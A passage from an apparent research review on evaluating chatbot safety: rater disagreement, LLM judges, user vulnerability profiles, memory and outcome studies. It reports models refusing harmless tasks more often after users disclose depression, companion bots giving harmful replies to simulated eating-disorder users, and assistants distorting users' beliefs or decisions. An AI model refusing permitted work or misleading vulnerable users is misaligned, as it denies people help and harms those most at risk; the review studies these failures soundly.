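Physicians disagreed no more than usual when the medicine was uncertain, perhaps because they could agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. They disagreed about twice as often when the user had left something out or written unclearly. But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The identity of the physician accounts for just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so consistently strict or lenient raters like those in the psychiatrists' study are not the main problem here. Most of the variation depends on the particular reply and criterion. Some of it may come from physicians who would rate the same case differently on another day, but the data can't show this because no physician rated the same case twice.

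### What would reduce each kind of disagreement

| Cause | More raters | Training and clearer rules | Discussion | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Random slips average out | Some help, especially with attention checks | Catches individual slips | Little help |
| Unclear rules | Average two readings of the rule | The main remedy | Shows where the rule is unclear | Little help |
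| Differing values | Show how opinion divides | Can impose one view | Clarifies the views but may not reconcile them | Can settle the factual part |
| Missing facts | Average more guesses | Can teach raters to say what they don't know | Shows which facts each rater assumed | Show how often the reply works out badly |

More raters make an average more stable, and a standard formula predicts by how much. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k similar raters has reliability

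k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

One psychiatrist's ratings of active listening had a reliability of 0.295. Averaging ratings from four psychiatrists would be enough to reach 0.60, which researchers usually call good. For boundaries, it would take 16. But even a very stable average can combine ratings from people who were answering different questions.

The same is true of votes. Suppose that 40% of all raters would call a conversation unsafe. A random panel of three would have an unsafe majority about 35% of the time, and a random panel of 101 about 2% of the time. The larger panel reports the majority view much more consistently, but 40% of raters would still call the conversation unsafe, and they might include everyone who has been in the user's position.

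Discussion works well when a rater has overlooked a sentence or the rule has a gap, but less well when the raters have different aims. Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer training would have resolved their psychiatrists' disagreements, and warn that it could produce conformity instead. A settled label may also hide a disagreement. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, 52 of the 94 final labels came from an agreed rule that the more experienced rater's view would prevail. The team repeated its analyses with the other rater's labels and reached the same conclusions, a useful check for anyone who settles disputes this way.

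Data on outcomes can settle some disputes that look like differences in values. Rater B's concern that a cold reply stops people from trying again is partly a prediction, and so is the belief that users need frequent reminders that they are talking to an AI. A company could randomly give some users an assistant that adds the reminder, then count how many users in each group contact a professional within a month. This would be better evidence than a debate between clinicians, who predict suicide poorly. But it could not settle how to weigh users who rely too much on a chatbot against users who lose the only support they can afford.

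When facts are missing, the rater needs information about the user, and an average outcome across many users shows how much those facts matter.

### Why agreement is not enough

Dropping difficult questions is an easy way to raise agreement between raters. For *TherapyGym* (2026), a system for testing and training therapy chatbots, raters scored conversations on standard skills from cognitive behavioural therapy. The team excluded two dimensions with low agreement, including how well the chatbot applied the therapy's techniques. The remaining scores are more consistent and give a reward model a clearer signal, but a chatbot trained on them is not directly rewarded for using the techniques well.

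An LLM judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Lyu and colleagues gave a Llama model the written safety rules and got identical verdicts in three runs on the same conversations. Of 65 replies that contained the emergency number 911 or the crisis line 988, the model marked 55 as lacking a crisis resource. When the team separately prompted the same model to check whether those 55 replies contained one, it classified 54 as containing one.

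Raters can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared LLM judges with clinicians on whether medical chatbots had left out something important. When a judge and a clinician both called a reply incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time. In 30.2% of cases their concerns were entirely different. A developer who used the judge's explanations to improve the chatbot would often fix something the clinician hadn't complained about.

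Developers often accept a model judge if it agrees with experts as well as the experts agree with each other. This standard gets easier to meet as the experts disagree more. In a small check for *EMPATH* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots, two clinicians' overall preferences matched in 47% of 17 comparisons. The judge matched one clinician 76% of the time and the other 60%. It passed easily, even though there was hardly any shared expert view for it to match.

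A judge fitted to human ratings also learns to overlook what the raters overlook. Suppose every rater approves the investment advice without noticing that the assistant never asked about upcoming bills. A judge that copies them perfectly has a kappa of 1 and makes the same mistake. A better judge that rated the advice lower because of the missing question would have a lower kappa, because kappa counts every disagreement with the raters as an error. Agreement with raters therefore can't show that a judge is better than they are.

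LLM judges can share a weakness even when nobody has fitted them to a particular panel. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and checked whether models recognised that something was missing. In a sample of 50 replies, four LLM judges rated between 66% and 84% as appropriate, while two independent clinicians rated 52% and 70% as appropriate.

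Afrasyab concluded that the deletion had removed relevant medical facts for 28 of these replies. The judges approved 79% of those on average, while the clinicians approved 46% and 68%. The sample is small, but the result is worrying for transcript review, where much of the work is noticing what the user didn't mention. The four judges agreed moderately well (kappa 0.65), so adding more of them might only have repeated the same leniency.

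The problem extends beyond missing facts. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which studied how models refuse harmful requests, found that model judges and people agreed well on whether a reply refused and whether it pointed to outside help. But the selected judge scored replies 0.56 points higher than one human rater and 0.94 higher than the other on whether they drew on sound psychology. A company can reasonably leave the simple checks to a judge, but it should keep comparing the judge's scores on the harder ones with human ratings.

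None of the agreement figures for VERA-MH or the psychiatrists' study come from conversations with real users. Bentley and colleagues say they do not yet know whether their results carry over to real conversations or to what happens to users afterwards. If clinicians and judges agree that a chatbot should have given a crisis number, that is good evidence that it broke the clinicians' standard, but it does not show whether following the standard prevents deaths.

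### Choosing what to do with differing ratings

Averaging is the usual choice, and it is reasonable when raters apply the same standard and make random mistakes. It works badly for the boundaries factor. If rater A gives a reply 4 and rater C gives it 2, the average is 3, which on the printed scale means a partial disclaimer and slightly too much direction. Neither psychiatrist judged the reply that way, but a reward model trained on the average would learn to score it as a 3.

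Jafari and colleagues recommend calculating reliability separately for each question, which helps reviewers see where averaging is safe. A majority vote on whether a reply included a phone number is unlikely to mislead, but an overall safety score that combines such checks with judgments about boundaries and empathy can hide the disagreements that matter most.

Another option is to keep every rating. Aroyo and colleagues published each person's answers along with their age group, gender and ethnicity, so that others can see whether a conversation divided raters in every group or mainly upset one group. A model could then learn to predict that 30% of people would find a reply unsafe, not only that most would not. Someone still has to decide whether 30% is enough to block the reply, but others can see that decision. This approach also needs many raters, and in HealthBench 94% of cases had exactly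 two, so most disagreements are split one to one.

Jafari and colleagues also suggest asking raters to declare their outlook before they begin. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits people in immediate danger. Choosing whom to weight is harder for a general-purpose assistant, because its next user could be in crisis or just curious about ways to cope with stress. The method also works only if people rate in line with what they declare. The three psychiatrists described their outlooks only after rating, so the idea still needs a proper test.

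Disputed items can also go to another rater. To check an automated grader, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared each of three senior physicians with the other two, and a fourth physician decided whenever those two disagreed. This works best for questions with an answer that a more careful reader could find. In a dispute about values, the outcome depends on who is chosen to decide. This method can also require many more reviews, about 6,600 if every disputed case in HealthBench were sent on.

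For a live assistant, Jafari and colleagues recommend treating strong disagreement as a reason for human review or more cautious behaviour. The extra reviewer should see the original ratings and the reasons for them. To keep the same dispute from coming back, the reviewer should also record whether the disagreement came from a slip, a gap in the rules, a difference in values or a missing fact.

Escalating only the replies that raters disagree about will miss any mistake they all make. If every rater approves the investment advice, nobody will review it again. A reviewer should therefore add a random sample of undisputed replies to the disputed ones, and give them all to someone who can ask the user a question or find out what happened next.

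## Telling the reviewer who the user is

Two raters can disagree about the same reply and both be right if they picture different users. One remedy is to tell them who the user is, since a single fact, such as whether a saver has other money, can greatly change the estimated risk. To do this, a reviewer needs to know how much a description of the user changes the ratings and where to get that description.

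### The same reply, with and without a profile

Kempermann and colleagues started with 2,700 Reddit posts about health and personal finance. A model turned the posts that sought advice into general questions, and two researchers picked six questions for each of eight themes, such as debt, diet and caring for relatives. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered the selected questions.

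People with postgraduate degrees who reported working in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile contained 14 facts, including income, debt, health and family situation. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and few friends.

One LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, scored each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for anyone who might ask the question and then for particular clients. Both sets of scores depended on how likely and severe any harm would be, and how well the reply guarded against it. The table averages the scores across the three models.

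| Topic | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Health | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

For highly vulnerable clients, the score fell by about two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". Without a profile, the judge scored replies as if the client's vulnerability were between low and medium.

One of the clients, Aisha Thompson, is 17 and has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question is how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The reply recommends eating a bit less, weighing yourself once or twice a week and measuring your waist every two weeks. This is ordinary advice for most people, but it could trigger a relapse in Aisha. The reply does tell anyone with a history of disordered eating to check with a professional, but only at the end.

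The other case that Kempermann and colleagues describe in detail is less convincing. James, a single father who earns $18,000 a year, has credit card debt and no savings, and the question is what to do with a small inheritance. They object that the reply suggests a savings account, which would earn far less than the debt costs him. But the reply suggests this only while he decides, and soon afterwards recommends paying off high-interest debt. A financial adviser might well have scored the reply higher than the judge did.

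The study's main weakness is the lack of a check against experts, but the judge's instructions also make the result harder to interpret. They allowed the judge to score one point lower than its other rules suggested for highly vulnerable users, and one point higher for users with strong resources. The instructions could therefore account for up to half of the two-point fall and all of the rise for users with low vulnerability. This makes the size of the effect uncertain, though its direction is believable.

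### When users describe themselves

If users gave these facts in their questions, the models could adapt their replies. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts from each profile to the question. For highly vulnerable clients, adding five facts reduced the gap between the scores with and without the full profile from about two points to about one. The remaining gap was smaller in finance (about 0.8) than in health (about 1.4). Overall, it is close to the one point the judge was allowed to deduct, so it may reflect the judge's instructions more than the replies.

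To choose the facts, they asked ten professionals per theme what mattered most for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models what they would be most likely to mention. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance. Users seem to have a good idea of what matters, but they may not include it in their prompts. For small investments, users put income, savings and debt at the top of their list, but few of the people who wrote actual prompts for Choukhmane and colleagues mentioned how quickly they could get at their money.

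The professionals also agreed much more on some themes than on others. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, their rankings scored 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for substance use and other risky habits. Developers therefore have no agreed list of what an assistant should ask about someone's drinking.

### Simulated users with different vulnerabilities

Kempermann and colleagues compared scores for the same reply. In SIM-VAIL, the test described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, the chatbot's replies could also change with the user.

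A model played users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each user also had one of six intents, such as seeking reassurance, asking permission to do something risky or glorifying their distress. The model played each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. An LLM judge scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

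Across these combinations, the risk of an intent depended on who had it. Chatbots generally behaved best with users who had OCD and worst with those who had psychosis or mania. But even users with OCD got more concerning replies when they tried to become dependent on the chatbot or wanted help with a risky action. When the model played healthy adults with the same six intents, the replies were significantly less concerning.

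These users also wrote different messages, so a careful reviewer could have spotted some of the differences in the transcripts. The result is a good reason to test chatbots with many kinds of user, but it is weaker evidence that identical text carries different risks for different users. The comparison by Kempermann and colleagues addresses that question more directly.

Twenty-seven doctors rated 375 exchanges from the conversations. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge's, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. The doctors saw one exchange at a time and did not know which vulnerability the model was simulating. Their ratings therefore give some support to the judge's reading of the text but can't confirm that a user's vulnerability changes the risk. A psychiatrist who had helped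 design the test rated a third of the conversations in full and agreed with the judge more closely (intraclass correlation 0.73).

The chatbots' behaviour tended to get worse as conversations went on. When the team rewrote the first seriously concerning reply to make it safer, the chatbot's replies were slightly less concerning over the next five turns. A reviewer who reads only the last exchange would miss where the concerning behaviour began. SIM-VAIL's developers intend it for comparing chatbots and warn against using it to predict what will happen to an individual user.

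### Facts from earlier conversations

Real users have often described themselves in earlier conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 conversations about health. An LLM judge scored the replies on the scale from Kempermann and colleagues, first without a profile of the user and then with one drawn from the user's earlier conversations.

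Without the profile, 21% to 26% of conversations in each country had at least one reply that scored 3 or lower. Giving the reviewer the profile raised this share by 13 to 17 percentage points. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe now looked unsafe. That is more than the net rise, so a smaller number must have gone from unsafe to safe. Ratings of fitness conversations changed the most, probably because exercise that suits a healthy adult can be dangerous for someone with a medical condition.

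This is the best evidence so far that context changes the ratings of real conversations, but the ratings still come from a model. One of the researchers read a sample and found a specific fault in all 128 conversations the judge had marked high-risk. The check did not cover risks the judge had missed, and it can't show whether the profile moved the other scores in the right direction.

ChatGPT itself now uses a narrower kind of history. In May 2026, OpenAI described its "safety summaries", which are notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. The notes are separate from ChatGPT's general memory, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI doesn't specify how long it keeps them. Mental health professionals advised on when the model should write a note, how much earlier context might matter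 and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

OpenAI tested the notes on difficult cases in which the danger became clear only across several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by the 39% already mentioned in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI does not give the starting rates or say whether these are relative gains. If they are, a 39% gain could be a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 20% to about 28%.

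In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a note can affect every later conversation that draws on it. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

### Remembering is different from using the memory well

An assistant can remember a crisis and still give advice at the wrong time. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) based simulated users on the donated chat histories of 22 people. Each simulated user had 60 sessions with an assistant that kept a memory of the user. In two of the three versions, the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety halfway through the sessions. Varying the crisis, the user's tone and whether the crisis came up again produced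 14,256 simulations.

CARE is a framework, developed with help from three clinicians, for judging whether advice suits the user's stage of recovery. For example, advice about long-term habits is premature for someone who says they can't stay safe right now, while a breathing exercise comes too late for someone who is ready to look for a therapist.

After a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in calm parts of the same conversations. The clinicians considered advice unproductive in only 1.8% of sessions, but the assistant often left out support they expected, such as following up or planning next steps.

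| Type of crisis | Sessions with missing support, user does not mention the crisis again | Sessions with missing support, user brings it up again |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 59% | 31% |
| Self-harm | 61% | 38% |
| Anxiety | 83% | 67% |

A reviewer who checked single replies for harmful statements would have passed most of these sessions. The reviewer needs to know about the earlier crisis to notice that a follow-up is missing. But Min and colleagues acknowledge that people who have chosen not to return to a painful subject may not welcome a reminder. The study also tested only one assistant, with a memory system the researchers built themselves, and used LLM judges for the ratings.

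Real conversations can change over time too. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed weekly conversations between 110 people and GPT-4.1 over four weeks, in which the chatbot could remember earlier sessions. A model sorted the users' messages and the chatbot's replies into categories, and the team estimated how likely the chatbot was to answer each category of message with each category of reply.

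The chance of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week when users described inner distress, and by about 6.5 points when the distress came from outside events. Replies to inner distress also became more likely to set a boundary, refer the user elsewhere or push back, by almost 4 points a week, though very few of these replies challenged what the user had said. In an exploratory comparison, GPT-4.1 also asked fewer questions about outside events when users had higher levels of depression, anxiety and loneliness.

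The mix of users' messages did not change noticeably over the four weeks, so a change in how often they mentioned distress doesn't explain why the chatbot asked less. It may have asked less because it remembered earlier answers, but the data include no version without memory for comparison. Whatever the reason, a reviewer who read only first-week conversations would overestimate how much the chatbot asks. Later transcripts may also contain fewer new facts about the user, even if the user's situation has changed.

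### Whether a judge uses the profile

Adding a profile to an LLM judge's instructions doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it properly. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges. The judges did better when the researchers explained recent slang they were unlikely to know. But when the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe", the judges mostly kept to the standards they had learned in training.

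These experiments used slang and safety rules, not user profiles, but a similar problem could arise with a client like Aisha. A judge that has learned to treat diet tips as harmless might keep approving them even after reading about her anorexia. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) studied replies that are safe for most people but risky for a particular group. According to Alloula and colleagues, it found that common safety judges missed many such cases even when they had the user's profile.

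The judge used by Kempermann and colleagues may have had the opposite problem, because its instructions encouraged lower scores for vulnerable people. A reviewer can check for both problems by pairing the same reply with different profiles. Aisha's history should lower the score for diet advice, but not for a correct explanation of how to reset a password. If it lowers both scores, the judge is reacting to the diagnosis rather than the risk.

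### Choosing which user to assume

A reviewer who lacks a fact about the user has four main options.

| Option | Main advantage | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Have the assistant ask | Gets current facts while the reply can still change | Takes the user's time, and answers may be incomplete or untrue |
| Use earlier conversations | Finds facts the user has already given | Loss of privacy, outdated facts, wrong inferences and stereotyping |
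| Rate the reply for a range of profiles | Shows which users the reply suits | Needs more ratings and misses users nobody thought to include |
| Assume the most vulnerable plausible reader | Protects people who disclose nothing | Can make replies too cautious for most users |

Asking the user works best when one known fact would change the advice, as in the savers' case. The assistant has to ask during the conversation, because a reviewer who reads the transcript later can't change the reply. The reviewer can still mark down an assistant that should have asked and didn't. Long lists of questions will drive some users away, and people who are ashamed of their debts or afraid of being sent to hospital may not answer honestly.

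Using the user's history avoids asking them these questions, but the history can be wrong. When Min and colleagues had a model extract facts from the donated chats, two researchers marked only 83.6% of a sample as faithful to the original. True facts also go out of date. Someone who had no savings in March may have a steady job and an emergency fund by September.

Even a correct fact about a user can lead a model to treat them worse. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) gave models tasks with no information about the user, with a short biography, or with a biography that disclosed a mental health condition. The added information, especially the disclosure, tended to make models refuse harmful tasks more often, but several also refused harmless tasks more often. A person who mentions depression could therefore get less help with unrelated everyday work.

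Stored personal context can also make harmful requests look legitimate to a model, as *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found. For example, a model with months of nursing conversations in memory might treat a question about lethal doses as coursework, even if the user is now in danger. A reviewer given the same history could make the same mistake.

A range of profiles is most useful before release, when there is no particular user to ask. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the companion app Replika with nine simulated people from five high-risk groups. Overall, 15.2% of its replies were harmful, but the figure was 62.5% when simulated users with eating disorders talked about trying to make up for having eaten. Juneja and Lomidze say that testing every type of user is infeasible, and one or two invented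 people cannot represent everyone with an eating disorder.

Reviewers should report the results for each group separately, because an average can hide low scores for the people most at risk. If 70% of users asking a finance question had low vulnerability, 20% medium and 10% high, the average based on the finance scores from Kempermann and colleagues would be about 5.1, slightly better than the score without any profile, even though the high-vulnerability users would get replies that scored 3.

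Assuming the most vulnerable plausible reader avoids this problem, but whether it is worthwhile depends on the precaution. Let p be the share of users who are vulnerable, B the average benefit of the precaution to each of them, and C its average cost to everyone else. The precaution does more good than harm if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

If 20 in 1,000 savers have no other money, a precaution meant for them does more good than harm only if it helps each of them more than 49 times as much as it harms each of the others. Asking about upcoming bills probably meets this test, because it takes a few seconds and could keep someone from losing their rent money. Refusing to discuss investing probably fails it, because 980 people would lose sound advice. A developer who gives extra weight to harm among vulnerable people would accept a lower ratio.

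Whether a reply needs a warning also depends on which users are plausible. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might well ask how to lose weight, so a reviewer can reasonably expect a warning near the start of that reply. The same warning in a reply about tax forms would only be a nuisance.

I would start with what the user has said and check whether the assistant asked about any missing fact that would change the advice. If the fact is still missing, the reviewer can rate the reply for two or three likely kinds of user. When the possible harm is serious and the precaution takes little effort, the reviewer should judge the reply by how well it suits the most vulnerable of them. A short description of the assumed user should go next to each score, so that another rater can see whether they disagree about the reply or about who received it.

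### What happens after the conversation

Even a complete and accurate profile describes the user only up to the end of the conversation. A low safety score for a saver with no other money is still a forecast, and checking it requires information about what happened afterward.

Aisha is an invented client, so nobody can find out whether the diet advice would have caused a relapse. The people who donated their ChatGPT histories are real, and some of them presumably acted on the health advice they got. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella measured how risky that advice looked but did not check whether it hurt anyone.

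## Studies that recorded both the conversation and what followed

Reviewers who rate a chatbot's advice rarely learn what the user did with it, but a few studies have also measured something about users' lives after the conversations. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most useful because the researchers read the conversations, tracked the users' later behaviour and compared it with that of a randomised control group.

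### Reflective conversations and unchanged behaviour

Foote and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to stop posting things like insults and threats on Reddit. With the agreement of seven Reddit communities, they contacted users who had just had a comment removed, if a classifier also scored that comment as toxic. About 12% (893 people) agreed to take part. Some went into a control group that had no conversation, and the rest were offered a chat with one of five versions of the chatbot. The 553 conversations had a median of three messages from each side.

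Some participants opened up, including one who wrote about being lonely and having nobody to talk to. Another called the conversation cathartic and promised to "spread less toxicity online".

The team then compared each participant's public comments from the four weeks before the removal with those from the four weeks after. They measured how toxic the comments were, how much the person posted, and whether moderators removed anything else. None of these measures differed significantly between the people assigned to a chatbot and the control group.

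Partway through, the researchers noticed that many participants found the chatbot condescending. They changed the invitation, made the chatbot's tone more casual, and had it ask about online behaviour in general instead of asking people to explain the removed comment.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| People who accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
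| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Significant effect on later behaviour | None | None |

The revised version had no measurable effect on what people posted, although its conversations were better than the earlier ones and would have looked like a success from the transcripts alone. Some of the difference between the two sets of transcripts may come from the new invitation, which probably attracted different people.

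Foote and colleagues also checked whether people who had reflective conversations improved while others got worse, but neither reflection nor hostility meaningfully predicted how a person's behaviour changed.

People who had posted more toxic comments beforehand were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot. A reviewer could therefore reasonably guess that a hostile user will go on posting more toxic comments than a friendly one, but that guess is about what the user is like and doesn't show whether the conversation helped.

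Foote and colleagues suggest several reasons for the mismatch. Participants may have said what they thought the chatbot or the researchers wanted to hear, or they may have meant what they said but not followed through. The people who had good conversations may also have been rare offenders with little room to improve.

The study could have missed a small effect because its participants were spread over five versions of the chatbot. The chatbots also ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a current model might be more persuasive. But participants did make the promises in these transcripts, whichever model they talked to, and a reviewer who took those promises as evidence of change would have been wrong on average.

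### Good answers that did not help

Few of the Reddit users had gone looking for help. People who ask a chatbot about a health problem have more reason to use its answers, but here too the quality of those answers can be a poor predictor of the outcome.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. For each scenario, participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The Oxford-led team randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or any method they would normally use.

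The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left out symptoms and did not always adopt the model's correct suggestions. A reviewer could therefore find the right condition in a transcript and assume the user had understood it, even though the user's final answer was wrong.

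The scenarios were invented, so nobody's health was at stake, and the models date from 2024. Better models may ask about the missing symptoms. A test of the model alone still would not show whether users acted on the answer.

In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) followed real behaviour for longer. They started with a chatbot that commented on people's food diaries using fixed templates, then added a language model to reword the templates and another model, trained on responses that experts had checked, to offer support with problems such as eating under stress.

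Both features did well when the team evaluated the text. Twenty crowd workers preferred the reworded messages about 65% of the time and found them more natural 72% of the time. The counselling model scored higher than five others in the team's review of their replies and on most automatic measures of similarity to the expert-checked responses.

The team then randomly assigned people to the plain chatbot, the reworded one or the full version, and 81 of them completed the seven-week trial. Neither feature consistently improved diet, mood or engagement. Only one of 18 comparisons of progress towards dietary goals (six goals for each of three pairs of groups) was statistically significant, which is about what chance alone would produce.

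The trial had fewer than 30 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But a developer relying on the crowd workers' preferences would have expected the reworded messages to keep people more engaged, and the trial gave no good evidence that they did.

### Pleasant conversations and loneliness

Users' own opinions of a conversation can also be misleading. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that 12,365 people took part, half in each group, and that those who talked to chatbots rated the conversations as enjoyable.

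Yet compared with the control group, they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressive feelings, and ate more dinners alone. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination and leave a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. If so, a reviewer would find the harm very hard to see, because a transcript doesn't show whether the user went out or called anyone afterward.

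The experiment tested the effect of asking people to have these conversations every day. People who choose when to talk to a chatbot might fare differently. Being told to discuss personal matters daily might also draw participants' attention to their loneliness, though that would not so easily explain why they ate more dinners alone.

A smaller trial found neither benefit nor harm from a chatbot. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot worked no better than the journal, even though its designers had made it highly supportive and raters tend to score supportive chatbot replies well.

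In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text or voice for four weeks and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The first version of the paper reported some apparent benefits of voice, but the updated version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

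The conversations did differ between conditions, in both the chatbot's behaviour and the users'. Someone reading them could have found real contrasts between, say, personal and impersonal chats and wrongly expected the users' lives to differ too. Because everyone in this trial used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

### How much people use a chatbot

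Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The French experiment makes the first explanation more plausible, because the researchers randomly selected who was asked to talk to a chatbot, but both explanations could be true.

Users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, showed the opposite pattern. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) studied 1,284 new users who answered short questionnaires in the app at the start and four weeks later. On average, their sleep, relationships and satisfaction with life improved a little, and they left home on slightly more days.

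The study measured how much people used Ash but not what they talked about. The table shows how well two of these measures predicted the answers at week four. The last two columns give the share of variation explained after accounting for the starting score.

| Answer at week four | Explained by starting score | Explained by days of use | Explained by messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 28.1% | 1.05% | 0.27% |
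| Relationship satisfaction | 37.0% | 1.15% | 0.14% |
| Sleep quality | 27.4% | 1.11% | 0.19% |
| Days the user left home | 36.6% | 0.64% | 0.22% |
| Working towards shared goals with Ash | 15.0% | 2.15% | 1.63% |

Ten more days of use over the four weeks was associated with a life satisfaction score about 0.27 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale. Users' answers to the single question asked at the start explained about 37 times as much of the variation in later life satisfaction as days of use did.

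Users who sent more messages were more likely to feel they were working with Ash towards shared goals, but the number of messages did not significantly predict sleep, satisfaction or leaving home. All the estimates for messages were slightly positive, so a larger study might confirm a tiny benefit, but it would be too small to help anyone judge how a particular user was doing.

Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest that encouraging people to return regularly may do more good than encouraging long conversations, but the evidence for this is weak. Nobody assigned people to use the app more or less often, so those who felt better may have found it easier to keep up a habit. People also often seek support when they feel unusually bad, so some of them would have improved anyway, and the study had no control group to compare them with. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes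 Ash, and a third received a stipend from it.

The study also included only people who answered the second questionnaire. They used Ash on an average of 17.7 of the 28 days and were more engaged than a random sample of its users. The sample therefore underrepresents people who quit because Ash made them feel worse or because they felt better and no longer needed it.

Together, the two studies suggest that an overseer shouldn't treat heavy use as a sign of either benefit or harm. The studies differed in their products, users and outcomes, and the researchers didn't control how much people used the chatbot in either one.

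### Outcomes that users report in the chat

An overseer with no follow-up survey can look for users who come back and say what happened. Sharma and colleagues tried this with the Claude conversations they had rated for the potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. They call such distortion "actualised disempowerment" when it happens.

A small model first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. If any rating was moderate or severe, the larger model also checked for signs that the distortion had occurred.

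| What may be distorted | Example of severe potential | Sign that it happened | Conversations with such a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | The user adopts the false belief or acts on it | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user relies on the assistant to decide what is right | The user regrets or resents having accepted its judgment | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many personal decisions | The user regrets doing what the assistant suggested | 0.018% |

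Finding no distorted value judgments does not mean there were none, because users seldom explain what their values were before the conversation.

Users' ratings don't show what happened after the conversation either. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A user who has just received a confident verdict on their partner's character may well be pleased with it. If they change their mind after acting on it, the rating they already gave won't reflect that.

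Users who never report back make these figures too low, but false alarms could inflate them. In 1.5 million conversations, 0.018% is about 270. If the model wrongly flagged signs of regret in just one conversation in 10,000, about 150 of those 270 would be false alarms. Missed cases probably far outnumber false alarms, but the transcripts can't show this.

The model also found these signs more often when users were strongly attached to the assistant or treated it as an authority. Such users may be easier to mislead. They may also return to the same conversation more often and so have more chances to mention what happened. The same model rated the attachment and the outcome from the same text, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

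### Users who do not return

Someone reading transcripts can't tell why a user didn't return. The advice may have worked, so the user has no more questions, or it may have gone badly, so the user no longer trusts the assistant. Some users are too ill to write, and some have died. A saver who missed the rent might open a banking app instead.

Users who come back may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people send a message that an assistant wrote for them, and 100 regret it. The table shows what an overseer would see if regretful and satisfied users returned at different rates.

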